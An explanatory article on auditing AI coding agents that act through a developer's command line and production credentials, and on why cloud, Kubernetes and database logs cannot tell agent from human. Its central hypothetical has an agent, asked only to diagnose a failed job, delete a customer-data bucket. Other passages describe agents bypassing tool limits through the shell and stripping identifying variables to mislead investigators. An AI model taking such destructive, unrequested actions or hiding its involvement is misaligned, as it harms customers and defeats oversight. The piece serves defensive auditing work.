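# Auditing and detecting AI agents that act through a person's command line and production credentials

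## How an agent on a laptop comes to hold production access

A coding agent is a program that carries out actions chosen by a language model, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command, on a developer's computer. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor. Developers' computers often also have access to production, the systems that a company's customers use. An agent on such a computer can change or delete live data, and the company's logs will usually record the change under the developer's name.

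That record is an audit log, which the company keeps so that it can later examine who did what, when and to which resource. The "who" in an audit log is a principal, the identity under which a system authorises and logs a request. A principal may be a person's account, a role that several people can take on, or a program's account. Attribution means establishing whether the person or an agent took a given action and, if it was an agent, which one. Attribution is easy with people and ordinary scripts, because a request under a developer's name came from the developer, from a script that anyone can read afterwards, or from a thief. It is harder when an agent works inside the developer's own login, because the agent is none of these.

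### Logging in from a terminal

A command-line interface, or CLI, is a tool that a person operates by typing commands instead of clicking buttons. The person types in a terminal window, where a program called the shell reads each line, runs the tool it names and prints the output. The line `aws s3 ls` runs the AWS CLI, the command-line tool for the cloud platform Amazon Web Services, and lists storage buckets, which are containers for files. AWS says the tool's functions are equivalent to those of its browser-based console, so a typed line can create a server, change a permission or delete a database. Other platforms have their own tools, such as kubectl for clusters of servers that run Kubernetes. Because a command is a line of text, another program can issue it as easily as a person can.

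AWS requires proof of identity before it accepts a command. Suppose a developer, Ana, starts her morning by typing `aws login`, a command AWS introduced in November 2025 (AWS, 2025). A browser window opens, she signs in as she would to the console, and AWS issues temporary credentials to her laptop. These expire after 15 minutes, but according to AWS's *Login credentials provider*, the CLI renews them automatically for up to 12 hours, so one sign-in covers a working day. The credentials are stored in a file under her home directory, where other AWS tools can use them without a new login.

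Ana's laptop can store credentials in other places too. An older command, `aws configure`, writes access keys that may have no expiry date to a plaintext file in a folder named `.aws`. Some developers put keys in environment variables, which are named values that a shell passes to every program it starts. The AWS CLI can also use a login to take on a role, a set of permissions that a person holds for a limited time. It then stores the role's temporary credentials on disk, and AWS notes that later commands reuse them until they expire. Developers who log in to remote machines over SSH often run an SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI agents. It keeps an unlocked private key in memory and answers login challenges for the user's other programs, so they can log in without seeing the key.

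When several credential sources exist, the AWS CLI checks them in a fixed order. AWS lists command-line options first, then environment variables, roles and single sign-on, the credentials file, and finally the machine's own identity. Developers rarely think about this order while working. Ana's shell settings select a profile named `prod`, which takes on a production role, so every terminal window she opens starts with that profile selected.

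### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how Codex CLI turns a request into commands. Codex runs on the laptop and combines the developer's typed request with standing instructions, the current folder, the name of the shell and a list of tools the model may use. One of these tools, `shell`, is described to the model as running a command and returning the output. Codex sends the combined text to the model, which normally runs on OpenAI's servers.

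The model responds with either a final message to the developer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives a command, such as `cat README.md` to print a file. Codex, not the model, runs the command on the laptop. Codex then appends the call and its output to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model, which responds with another tool call or a final message. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the developer.

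Claude Code follows the same pattern. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the process into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, with each step depending on what the previous one returned. The developer states a goal, and the agent chooses commands as it works. A different error message from one command may change the commands that follow. Because the model's output is sampled, even the same request in the same folder may produce different commands each time.

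### Who approves a command

The person may have to approve a command the model proposes before it runs in the shell. In Claude Code, this depends on the permission mode. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode waits for the person's approval before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Developers can write rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many will want to, because a long task otherwise produces many prompts.

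From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code in auto mode instead of manual mode, unless a setting specifies another mode. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place. Claude Code first applies any rules that the developer or the company has written. It then allows read-only actions and most edits within the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the person. Another mode skips almost all checks, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

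The classifier's default block list includes production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and deletion of data-holding resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name. In principle, auto mode should therefore stop an agent that sets out to delete a production bucket, but Anthropic warns that the mode does not guarantee safety. One limitation is that Claude Code leaves out the results of earlier commands when it sends an action to the classifier. This prevents hostile text in a file or web page from manipulating the classifier directly, but it also removes any earlier output that would have revealed what a bucket holds. The classifier has to judge largely from the request, the project's instructions and the commands.

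A mistaken approval is also hard to undo. Claude Code saves copies of files before editing them so that it can restore them, but Anthropic says it cannot reverse changes to databases, deployments and other remote systems this way.

### Why the agent needs no password

The command that reaches the shell is the same text with or without a prompt, and it runs with the same authority. Every running program belongs to a user account, and a program that starts another normally passes on that account and a copy of its environment variables. When Ana starts an agent from her terminal, the agent runs as Ana, and so do the shell it starts and the AWS CLI that the shell starts. Ordinary file permissions depend on the user account a program runs under, so the AWS CLI can open Ana's stored credentials exactly as it would if she had typed the command.

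Anthropic says of its agent, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." When an agent runs `aws s3 ls`, for example, the AWS CLI signs the request with the person's credentials and sends it to AWS. AWS accepts the request after checking that the signature is valid and that the role may perform the action. Nobody has to give the agent a password, and the model never needs to see a key, because it only has to write the command.

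Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, reach the same conclusion by comparing coding agents with operating systems. They took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for each one in current agents. Only 11 carried over intact, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. They argue that model output runs by default with the user's full authority, and that approval prompts narrow that authority only at the agent's edge. In their experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, a file write that the agent's file tool refused could still go through the shell, and sub-agents, which an agent starts for parts of a task, inherited their parent's permissions. The experiments tested whether particular boundaries hold, not how often agents cross them in daily use.

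A sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a command may reach, can stop an agent from inheriting the person's access. If it hides the credentials folder or cuts off the network, the call to AWS fails. But an agent that has to investigate something in AWS needs access to it, and once a command has both the credentials and a connection, the sandbox doesn't limit what the role may do there. Bolin also points out that Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and that tools from other sources must enforce their own limits.

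Developers' roles tend to grant broad permissions because their designers counted on a person's judgement. AWS makes this point in guidance on its security blog about administrator roles that can delete any file in storage, since the person holding such a role knows which files matter. In the same guidance, AWS reports, without giving figures, that developers often let agents use their administrator credentials, shared development roles or even production roles.

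### Hosted agents and MCP servers

An agent that runs on a company server can use its own role instead of Ana's login. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for hosting agents, the company chooses an execution role when it sets up the agent, and an administrator decides what that role may do. The agent works under that role or under narrower credentials that it obtains through the role. The audit log can then show the agent's own role as the principal, although the role's name alone does not identify the employee who asked for the work.

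An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. Instead of writing a shell command, the model names a tool and supplies its inputs, and the server makes the underlying calls. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025) examines how these servers get their credentials. When a server runs on the developer's laptop, the agent's application starts it and passes it keys from a local configuration file. For a remote server, the developer typically signs in through OAuth, a standard for granting an application access without giving it a password. With the remote servers assessed in the paper, the agent ended up with the same access as the person who had authorised it.

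An MCP server gives a company a separate program where it can restrict or record what the agent does, but it does not necessarily reduce the agent's authority. AWS recommends MCP servers over direct access where possible, but warns that an agent with a shell can bypass them entirely. If Ana's agent has an AWS MCP server configured and the AWS CLI installed, it can use either, and any AWS command it runs in the shell still uses her production role.

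### Ana and the deleted bucket

Ana's company keeps its production systems and a staging copy for testing in the same AWS account. When a staging job fails, she asks her agent to find out why. The session is in Manual mode, but some weeks ago she got tired of approving harmless lookups and added a rule that lets any command beginning with `aws` run without a prompt.

The agent runs a dozen AWS CLI commands to list jobs, read error messages and look through several buckets. The error is about leftover files, and the agent concludes that a bucket of old-looking reports is the cause. It runs `aws s3 rb` with `--force`, which deletes the files in a bucket and then the bucket itself. The reports belonged to customers, and the bucket had no earlier versions of them. Meanwhile, Ana has been running her own AWS commands in a second window to investigate a slow database. Both windows use the `prod`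 profile and the same stored credentials.

This raises the questions of whether Ana or the agent deleted the bucket, and whether anyone could have recognised the deletion as harmful, ideally before it took effect.

To establish who acted, a security team normally checks the audit log for the principal, time and network address. Commands from either window are logged under Ana's production role and her laptop's address. The team can ask Ana, who will say that she did not type the command, but she would quite possibly say the same if she had typed it by mistake. The team therefore has to look for something else that distinguishes the two windows, either in the request that reached AWS or in records on the laptop.

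Teams recognise harm using rules that raise an alert for particular events, and baselines, which are statistical descriptions of normal activity used to spot unusual activity. AWS recommends both for agents, with alarms for unusual access patterns and for deletions in production. With conventional software, a team can also read the code beforehand and list every call it will make. An agent's code shows which tools are available to the model, but not which of them it will use or on what. In Ana's case, the role had permission to delete buckets, the request came from her usual machine during working hours, and people in her position do sometimes delete buckets on purpose. An alert on every bucket deletion would have caught this one, though probably after the files were gone, and would also have flagged every deletion her colleagues intended.

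## What production logs record about who acted

CloudTrail, the audit log service for AWS accounts, recorded the deletion of the reports bucket. It records requests to AWS, not typed commands, and the AWS CLI may turn one command into many requests. The agent's `aws s3 rb --force` sent a series of requests to delete the files, then a DeleteBucket request to remove the empty bucket. CloudTrail classes file deletions as data events, which it logs only if the company has turned on data event logging. Ana's company had not, so its investigation starts from a single DeleteBucket record.

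### The fields of a CloudTrail record

The fields that describe the action are easy to interpret. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines `eventTime` as the time AWS completed the request. The time comes from the clock of the AWS machine that handled the request, so a wrong clock on the laptop doesn't affect it. `eventSource` and `eventName` give the service and the action, here Amazon's storage service S3 and DeleteBucket. `requestParameters` holds the details sent with the request, such as the bucket's name. If a request fails, `errorCode` gives the type of error.

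The `userIdentity` fields, which AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* explains, identify who made a request. For Ana, `type` is AssumedRole, which means that the request used temporary credentials for a role. The `arn`, a unique name in AWS's standard format, ends with the role name and the session name. Whoever takes on the role can choose the session name, and Ana's settings put her own name there. Administrators who want a more reliable identifier can require a source identity, which identifies the original user and stays the same when that user switches roles. `accessKeyId` identifies the key that signed the request but doesn't include its secret part.

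Within `userIdentity`, the `sessionContext` fields describe where the temporary credentials came from. `creationDate` is when AWS issued them. `mfaAuthenticated` shows whether the user also authenticated with a second device, such as a phone. This value describes the session, so it doesn't show that a person was present for a particular request. If Ana confirmed her login on her phone at nine, the value can still be "true" on a request that a program sends half an hour later. An optional field, `signInSessionArn`, identifies the sign-in behind a request. Ana signed in once for both windows, so this field doesn't distinguish them, though it might have if she had signed in separately for each.

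Two more fields describe the sender's side of the connection. `sourceIPAddress` is the network address the request came from, which may be the same for everyone in an office building. `userAgent` describes the software that sent the request. The term long predates AI agents and covers any client program, including a web browser. In a sample record in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, the field contains the versions of the AWS CLI and Python, the operating system and the subcommand `cloudtrail.start-logging`. It also contains `prompt/off`, which refers to a CLI feature that suggests completions while a person types, not to a model's prompt. The client software writes this text, and AWS has not verified it.

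### Two records from Ana's morning

Suppose Ana typed a command to look up her slow database 24 seconds before the agent deleted the bucket. The table shows shortened records of both actions, with invented values.

| Field | Ana's command | The agent's command |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | AssumedRole | AssumedRole |
| `arn` (ending) | assumed-role/prod-admin/ana | assumed-role/prod-admin/ana |
| `accessKeyId` | ASIA…EXAMPLE | ASIA…EXAMPLE |
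| `creationDate` | 08:52:40 | 08:52:40 |
| `mfaAuthenticated` | true | true |
| `sourceIPAddress` | 203.0.113.64 | 203.0.113.64 |
| `userAgent` | aws-cli/2 … command/rds.describe-db-instances | aws-cli/2 … command/s3.rb |
| `eventTime` | 09:41:07 | 09:41:31 |
| `eventName` | DescribeDBInstances | DeleteBucket |
| `requestParameters` | database: orders | bucket: customer-reports |

Every field from `type` to `sourceIPAddress` matches. The access key and its creation time match because both windows use the same stored credentials. When those expire, both windows switch to the same new key.

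The remaining differences come from the commands, not from who issued them. If Ana had typed `aws s3 rb` herself, the `userAgent` would also have ended in `s3.rb`, and her DeleteBucket record would have differed from the agent's only in its time and the IDs assigned to each request. An agent or a CLI can add a label to the `userAgent` text, but AWS accepts requests without one.

### Kubernetes and database logs

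Kubernetes has its own audit log. Kubernetes' *Auditing* lists "who initiated it?" among seven questions that the log allows administrators to answer. The API server, which receives every request to the cluster, logs no events unless an administrator supplies a policy file. The policy also sets how much detail each entry contains, from the user, time, resource and action up to the full text of the request and response.

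If Ana's agent runs `kubectl delete` on a production service, the `user` field of the audit event shows the user that Kubernetes authenticated. kubectl takes that login from Ana's configuration file, so the field is the same whether she or the agent ran the command. A separate field, `impersonatedUser`, has a value only when a client explicitly asks to act as another user, which an ordinary kubectl command does not do. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* warns that `userAgent` comes from the client and "must not be trusted", and that a client can set every address in `sourceIPs` except the last.

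Database logs often contain less. *Error Reporting and Logging*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, lists default settings that do not log successful statements or connections. Each line the server does write begins with only a time and a process number. With these settings, a statement that emptied a customer table would normally leave no line in the log. Administrators can turn on statement logging, but the manual warns that logged statements may reveal sensitive data, including plaintext passwords.

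With statement logging on and the log in CSV format, each line also includes the database user, the client's address and port, a session ID and an application name. The client typically sets the application name when it connects. PostgreSQL's command-line tool, psql, sends `psql` by default whether a person or an agent starts it. The session ID is more useful because Ana's window and the agent would have separate connections, so their statements would have different session IDs. The team would still need another source to find out which connection was whose. If the developers share one database account, as some teams do, the user name wouldn't narrow the search to Ana.

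*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) claims that when an agent uses a person's credential, no downstream log can distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that builds a control system for agents, and their paper contains no measurements. The documentation for CloudTrail, Kubernetes and PostgreSQL supports the claim for the fields that record identity. The claim is too broad for logs as a whole, because some services also record the route by which a request arrived, and a separate login or connection can leave a trace.

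### What the server can verify

This limit comes from authentication. Each system logs the identity it authenticated, and it authenticates a credential. When the AWS CLI sends a request, it computes a signature from the request, the time and the secret key. AWS repeats the calculation and compares the results. A match shows that the sender had the key and that nobody altered the signed parts of the request in transit. The calculation doesn't include which program started the CLI, or which person or model chose the command.

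*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. It describes two things a service has to authenticate when an agent acts for a user: the agent software, and the user along with the user's decision to delegate particular permissions. When a coding agent runs the AWS CLI under a developer's login, AWS authenticates only the developer's credential. South recommends replacing this kind of impersonation with delegation, in which a credential names both the person and the agent.

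CloudTrail can record a second party if AWS has authenticated one. For example, a customer can give an outside company, which AWS calls a product provider, temporary access to the customer's AWS account. In AWS's sample record, the `arn` contains a role named Alice, and another field, `invokedByDelegate`, contains the account number of the provider that acted. The records of Ana's agent lack this field because the agent identified itself to AWS only as Ana's session.

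CloudTrail cannot log information that stays on the laptop or goes only to the company that runs the model, because AWS never receives it. The DeleteBucket request contained a bucket name and a signature, but not Ana's instruction, the agent's reason for the deletion or anything about approval. The record would be the same whether Ana had read and approved the deletion, her standing rule had let it through or a classifier had allowed it. The agent's transcript on the laptop may contain some of the missing information.

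The missing instruction matters more with an agent than with older software. South points out that clicking a button or completing a form clearly shows what the user intends, whereas an agent has to interpret a loosely worded request. Audit logs never recorded intent, but investigators could usually infer it, since someone who sends a request to delete a bucket probably means to delete it. That inference would be wrong in Ana's case, because she asked for an explanation and AWS received a deletion request.

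### How much the record counts as evidence

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's belief. For two competing explanations it has a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how much more probable one explanation is than the other before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds express the same thing afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. In this case:

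likelihood ratio = P(record, if the agent acted) ÷ P(record, if Ana acted)

Suppose the team learns that the agent ran twelve commands that morning and Ana ran four. With no other evidence, it might start with odds of 3 to 1 that the agent sent any particular request, a probability of 75 percent. The identity fields in the DeleteBucket record would have the same values whether the agent or Ana sent the request, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. A thousand more records with the same identity fields wouldn't help, because each would multiply the odds by 1.

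The same fields are excellent evidence of whose credentials the sender used. If Ana's colleague Ben had deleted the bucket under his own login, the record would contain his session name and access key. The chance of finding Ana's there is tiny, so the ratio in favour of Ana's session over Ben's is very large. Investigators who are used to working out whose login was used may read "ana" in the log and mistakenly think they have learned who acted.

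The requested action can shift the odds that the agent acted, at least in principle. If agents deleted buckets twice as often per command as developers do, a deletion event would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and would raise the original odds of 3 to 1 to 6 to 1. But a team would have to measure such rates, which would change with the model, the task and the developer. Evidence from outside the production log could be much stronger. A trace on the laptop that was nine times as probable if the agent acted than if the developer did would raise the original odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent.

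### Investigating with the log alone

Incident responders first try to stop further damage, and CloudTrail gives them enough information to do that. The record identifies the role and the access key, and where it includes the sign-in session, AWS says administrators can write a policy to revoke that session. Revoking it would stop the agent, but it would also lock Ana out while she is trying to repair a production database.

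The responders then need to find out what else the same actor did, which is harder. They can list every request made under Ana's role that morning, but they can't filter for the ones the agent sent, so they have to review the agent's dozen lookups together with Ana's own work. They have the same problem checking whether other agents in the company have made similar mistakes, because the log records those agents' requests under other developers' names.

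In an insider investigation, a company tries to establish whether an employee deliberately misused legitimate access. CloudTrail shows that someone using Ana's login from her usual IP address deleted customers' reports. The record would look the same if she had deleted them on purpose and then blamed her agent, or if an outsider had planted instructions in a file and the agent had followed them. Neither Ana nor her employer could use the log to prove whether she deleted the reports deliberately.

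AU-10, a control in the American standards body NIST's security catalogue SP 800-53, covers cases in which somebody denies having performed an action. It requires a system to provide "irrefutable evidence that an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed certain actions. *Audit and Accountability*, from FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, quotes this wording and includes the deletion of data among those actions.

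Ana's agent is a process acting on behalf of an individual, so a company under this rule could argue that a record in her name satisfies the sentence whether she or the agent deleted the bucket. The argument works only because the words in brackets let either actor count. Open Security Architecture's *AU-10 Non-repudiation* reproduces the control's explanatory text, which lists determining whether an individual took a specific action as one use of such evidence. The argument fits that text less well, because the CloudTrail record doesn't show whether Ana or her agent deleted the bucket.

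### Passing an audit

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, applies to systems that handle card data. A log can meet its requirement for log contents without showing who acted. WithPCI's *10.2.2 Audit logs record the following details for each auditable event* reproduces the list of required contents: the user's identification, the type of event, the date and time, success or failure, the origin, and the affected data or resource. The DeleteBucket record covers all six.

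Another requirement, 8.2.1, is that every user have a unique ID. Its stated objective, according to WithPCI, is that "All actions by all users are attributable to an individual." The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which maintains the standard, explains in *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?* that if every action is attributable to an individual user ID, a company can hold people accountable and contain misuse faster.

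An ID identifies who acted only if a single actor uses it, which is presumably why the council restricts shared accounts such as `root` to exceptional circumstances. Under Ana's arrangement, every action is attributable to her ID, and she is an individual, so an auditor who took the words literally might find nothing wrong. The council's answer does not cover an agent that uses a developer's personal account, so in practice the assessor would have to decide whether such an account counts as shared.

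The council's guidance on AI is clearer. PCI SSC's *AI Principles* recommends that companies give AI systems their own trackable, revocable credentials. It also recommends logs that let a company trace an action to the AI system that performed it and a person responsible for it. Where possible, the logs should be detailed enough for an auditor to examine the prompts and the reasoning that led to the output. CloudTrail alone could not provide such logs for Ana's agent. But the council describes the principles as guidance only, so a company could log everything on the required list and still follow none of these recommendations.

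Separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task between people so that no one can abuse it alone, depends on the same identities. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* describes the aim as reducing the risk of harmful activity "without collusion". A common rule requires one developer to write a change to production and another to approve it. The system that enforces the rule typically compares two accounts.

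Suppose Ana's agent writes a change under her login and Ben's agent approves it under his. The log shows two people, as a two-person review rule requires, even if neither has read the change. PCI SSC advises against letting AI systems give management-level approvals, but a company can't enforce that advice from a log in which Ben's approvals look the same as his agent's. Giving agents their own accounts would separate the two, but the company would also need a rule that an agent's approval doesn't count as a second person's. Otherwise Ana's agent could approve her changes from its own account, and the log would show two identities when Ana was the only person involved.

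### Responsibility and attribution

Some vendors favour logging an agent's actions under the user's name. Salesforce's *Security Best Practices* for its hosted MCP servers presents this as a safeguard. Every tool call runs with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection, and the audit trail attributes every action to that user. Salesforce allows no service accounts and no operation outside a user's context, and describes the result as "maintaining human accountability for all transactions".

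There is a good case for this design, because an agent can't be held accountable for its mistakes. PCI SSC likewise says that AI systems cannot take on responsibility, and that ultimate responsibility must come down to a single individual. If a log showed only "agent-417", the company might have no one to contact, and employees could treat the agent's errors as nobody's fault. A developer who knows that her name will be on every action has a reason to supervise the agent and to limit what it may do.

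Responsibility concerns who has to answer for an action, while attribution concerns who or what caused it. A company can decide in advance that Ana answers for everything that happens under her login, but that decision doesn't determine whether she typed a particular command. She can be responsible for a command she didn't type, just as a restaurant owner answers for a meal that a cook has spoiled.

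The company also needs to know what caused the deletion to judge responsibility fairly and prevent a repeat. If Ana typed the wrong bucket name, the company might require confirmation before deletions. If the agent deleted the bucket under her standing rule, she was careless in a different way, and the remedy is a narrower rule. If the agent acted against a clear instruction, the company may need to raise the matter with the vendor. If her employer gave her a role that could delete customers' data and then told her to use an agent with it, some of the responsibility lies with whoever made those decisions. The log record would be the same in all of these cases, though the company would know from Ana's name whom to ask first.

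A company can log both the accountable person and the route a request took. Salesforce records requests that come through its hosted MCP servers under the user's name and assigns them a category that administrators can filter by. An investigator still may not be able to tell which agent sent a request. Salesforce can assign this category only because the requests pass through a server it runs, but Ana's agent used the AWS CLI on her laptop, with no such server in between.

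## Telling from a request whether an agent sent it

If the DeleteBucket request had contained some sign of the agent, Ana's employer could have learned from the log alone that an agent deleted the bucket. An agent's tools can add a label to the requests they send, and AWS adds one to requests that arrive through certain MCP servers. Without a label, an investigator can only look for patterns, such as timing, that differ between agents and people.

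### Environment variables and the User-Agent header

Many coding agents identify themselves to the programs they start by setting an environment variable. Claude Code sets `CLAUDECODE`, Cursor sets `CURSOR_AGENT`, and Gemini CLI sets `GEMINI_CLI`. A command-line tool that the agent runs inherits the variable. If the tool is written to check for it, the tool can include the agent's name in the User-Agent header, which CloudTrail logs as `userAgent`.

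Databricks, which runs a platform for storing and analysing data, does this in several of its tools. *Add AI coding agent detection to User-Agent header* (Vikrant Puppala, 2026) added the feature to the connector that Python programs use to send queries to Databricks. The connector looks for seven variables, each for a different agent. If it finds exactly one, it adds the agent's name to the User-Agent header, so a query from Claude Code has the header `PyDatabricksSqlConnector/4.2.5 agent/claude-code`. Otherwise it adds nothing. Databricks released the change in version 4.2.6.

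Puppala chose the exactly-one rule to avoid ambiguous attribution, and it stops the connector from guessing between two agents. But if Claude Code starts Cursor's agent to do part of a task, the second agent's queries run with both variables set, and the connector sends them without a label, as it would for a person. In the same case, version 0.104.0 of the Databricks Python SDK, a separate library for controlling the platform, reports `agent/multiple`. The Aspire CLI, a tool for .NET developers, lists every agent it detects and would report "claude, cursor", according to its source file *CodingAgentDetector.cs*. Either report would be more useful than the connector's missing label to an investigator who only wants to know whether an agent was involved.

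Even a single variable can identify the wrong product. According to the documentation of *is-ai-agent*, a detection library for the programming language Rust, the coding agent Amp also sets `CLAUDECODE`, for compatibility. Qwen Code, which began as a modified copy of Gemini CLI, still sets `GEMINI_CLI`. The library therefore checks for Amp's and Qwen Code's own variables first. Neither agent is on the original list of seven in Databricks' connector, so the connector would presumably label Amp's queries as Claude Code's and Qwen Code's as Gemini CLI's.

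Two conventions, `AGENT` and `AI_AGENT`, are meant to replace this growing list of variables with a single one that contains the agent's name, but neither has become standard across agents. GitHub Copilot's agent mode in VS Code sets `AI_AGENT` to `github_copilot_vscode_agent`, while OpenCode sets `AGENT` to 1, which shows that an agent is running but not which one. Tools also handle conflicting variables differently. If `AGENT=goose` is left over in a shell that Claude Code is using, *is-ai-agent* reports Goose because it reads the general variables first, while Databricks' SDK reports Claude Code because it gives precedence to product-specific variables.

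A product name also doesn't identify which session sent a request. If Ana had two Claude Code sessions running, both would produce the label `agent/claude-code`. Some agents provide a more specific identifier. Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, which stays the same for all the sub-agents and programs in one conversation, and Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID`. If a tool copied this value into every request, a company could pick out all the requests from one session. Gemini CLI doesn't make its session identifier available to ordinary commands.

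### Why these labels are only advisory

Most of this detection code serves purposes other than investigation. Puppala wanted to let Databricks measure how much of its connector's use comes from agents. The Aspire CLI collects the names as usage data for its makers. *agenthint*, a detection library, helps tools choose suitable output, such as plain text without animations or prompts when an agent is likely to be reading. Its documentation calls detection advisory and rules out its use for "authentication, authorization, sandboxing, or policy enforcement". Errors matter more in an investigation than in choosing output, because a wrong guess about who deleted customers' reports could get someone fired.

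Some variables also appear when a person is typing. `REPL_ID` exists in every workspace on the online coding service Replit, so *agenthint* gives it low confidence, but the Aspire CLI counts it as a sign of an agent. The Aspire CLI also accepts `CURSOR_TRACE_ID` alone, while *is-ai-agent* accepts it only with a particular setting for displaying long output, which distinguishes Cursor's agent from a person using Cursor's terminal. The Aspire CLI accepts `COPILOT_GITHUB_TOKEN` too, so if a developer keeps that token in her shell settings, the CLI could attribute every command she types to Copilot.

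A label that correctly marks an agent's commands can also remain after the agent has finished. VS Code sets Copilot's variables on the terminals where the agent runs commands, so a command the developer later types in one of those terminals inherits the same variables.

The opposite error, a missing label, can occur at several points. The agent has to set a variable, the variable has to reach the tool, and the tool has to recognise it and copy it into the request. When an agent runs a command on a remote machine over SSH, the variable is usually lost, because SSH doesn't normally forward the whole environment. The variable is also lost when a program starts others with a clean environment. Detection code can also differ in how it treats variables that are set but empty. The connector ignores them, while the Databricks SDK counts some of them as present.

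All of these errors can happen without any intent to deceive, but misleading an investigator on purpose is also easy, because any program running under Ana's account can set or remove an environment variable for the commands it starts. Ana could set `CLAUDECODE` herself, delete the bucket and blame the agent. An agent could remove the variable before running a command, or send the request with a tool that never looks for it. The server receives only the finished text and cannot check it. AWS similarly warns in *AWS global condition context keys* that people can use modified browsers to send any value they like in Referer, another client-supplied header, and that companies should not rely on it to keep unauthorised parties out.

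A self-declared label is most useful when everyone is cooperating. A team can use it to estimate how many of last month's queries came from agents, or to help decide which session to examine first after an accident. The label is much weaker evidence in an insider investigation, because the suspect may have written it.

Whether a request carries an agent label depends on the tool. Puppala modelled the connector's code on detection already present in Databricks' own command-line tool. The sample AWS CLI record described earlier has no agent label, and AWS's guidance on agents that use the shell relies on restricting permissions and offers no label for their requests. A company can test its own tools by having an agent run a harmless lookup and reading the resulting log entry. It would need to repeat the test after updates, since Databricks changed its treatment of multiple agents within months.

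### Commit trailers and GitHub's audit log

Agents that write code can also leave a label in the code's history. In Git, a version control system, developers save changes as commits, each with a message. The message can end with trailers, which are lines in a standard form, such as `Co-Authored-By:` followed by a name. Puppala's change, which adds code for detecting agents, has one trailer that lists Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author and another that records Puppala's sign-off. Its description on GitHub also includes a note that Claude Code generated it.

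The two trailers identify a person who accepted the change and a model that contributed to it, which is more than Ana's CloudTrail record contains. But they don't show who wrote which line, or whether Puppala read the whole change before signing off. Like the User-Agent label, a trailer is ordinary text. The agent usually writes it, but the developer can delete it, add it to work she did alone, or lose it when she combines several commits and rewrites the message.

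Trailers are useful for production changes that pass through a code repository. If Ana's company described its storage buckets in configuration files and deleted a bucket by removing it from a file, a trailer on that commit could name the agent. The company could also require a second person to review the commit before it took effect. Ana's agent deleted the reports bucket with a direct command, so there was no commit to add a trailer to.

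GitHub has two audit log fields that address the question more directly. `actor_is_agent` marks an action as an agent's, and `agent_session_id` identifies the session. GitHub is well placed to fill in these fields for an agent it runs itself, since it knows when it started the agent and for whom. It has the same difficulty as AWS when an agent on a laptop uploads commits with the developer's key, because GitHub authenticates the key but doesn't learn which program used it. The fields also cover only actions on GitHub. If code on GitHub triggers a deployment, the production system logs what follows separately, and an investigator has to connect the two logs.

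### Labels that AWS adds

AWS can label a request more reliably when it passes through a server that AWS runs. *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* introduces two context keys, which are pieces of information about a request that AWS's permission system, IAM, can check. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true when the request came through an MCP server that AWS manages. `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the name of that server, such as `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com` for the one that controls Kubernetes clusters. The general-purpose AWS MCP Server can call more than 15,000 AWS operations, so an agent can use it for much of what it might do with the AWS CLI.

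Suppose Ana's agent had used the AWS MCP Server to delete the bucket. The model would have called the `aws___call_aws` tool, and the agent's software would have sent the call, signed with Ana's credentials, to the server. The server would have checked the signature, added the two context keys and forwarded the request to S3, which would have allowed or denied it under the policies that already applied to Ana's role.

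A policy can use the keys to treat the same role differently depending on how a request arrives. AWS gives an example that denies `s3:DeleteObject` and `s3:DeleteBucket` when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. With that policy, S3 would have refused the agent's deletion, but Ana could still have deleted a bucket by typing the command. A company can also set such a rule for all its accounts, or block every action that arrives through the managed servers.

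AWS describes the key in two ways, so administrators have to word these policies carefully. Its security guidance says the key is absent when a request doesn't come through a managed MCP server. Its reference page says the key is false when a person or role calls a service directly, but lists the key as available only for requests from an MCP server. The example policy works under both descriptions because it applies only when the value is true. A policy that allowed deletion only when the value was false wouldn't establish that a person was typing, and it might also block Ana, because a missing key can make a condition fail.

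### What the AWS label adds to the log

The label also appears in CloudTrail. For a request from a managed MCP server, the fields `invokedBy`, `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent` all contain the server's name, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`. The identity fields still show the developer's role and session, so an investigator can see whose authority the agent used. The investigator can also filter for requests that came through the server, which was impossible with the record of Ana's deletion.

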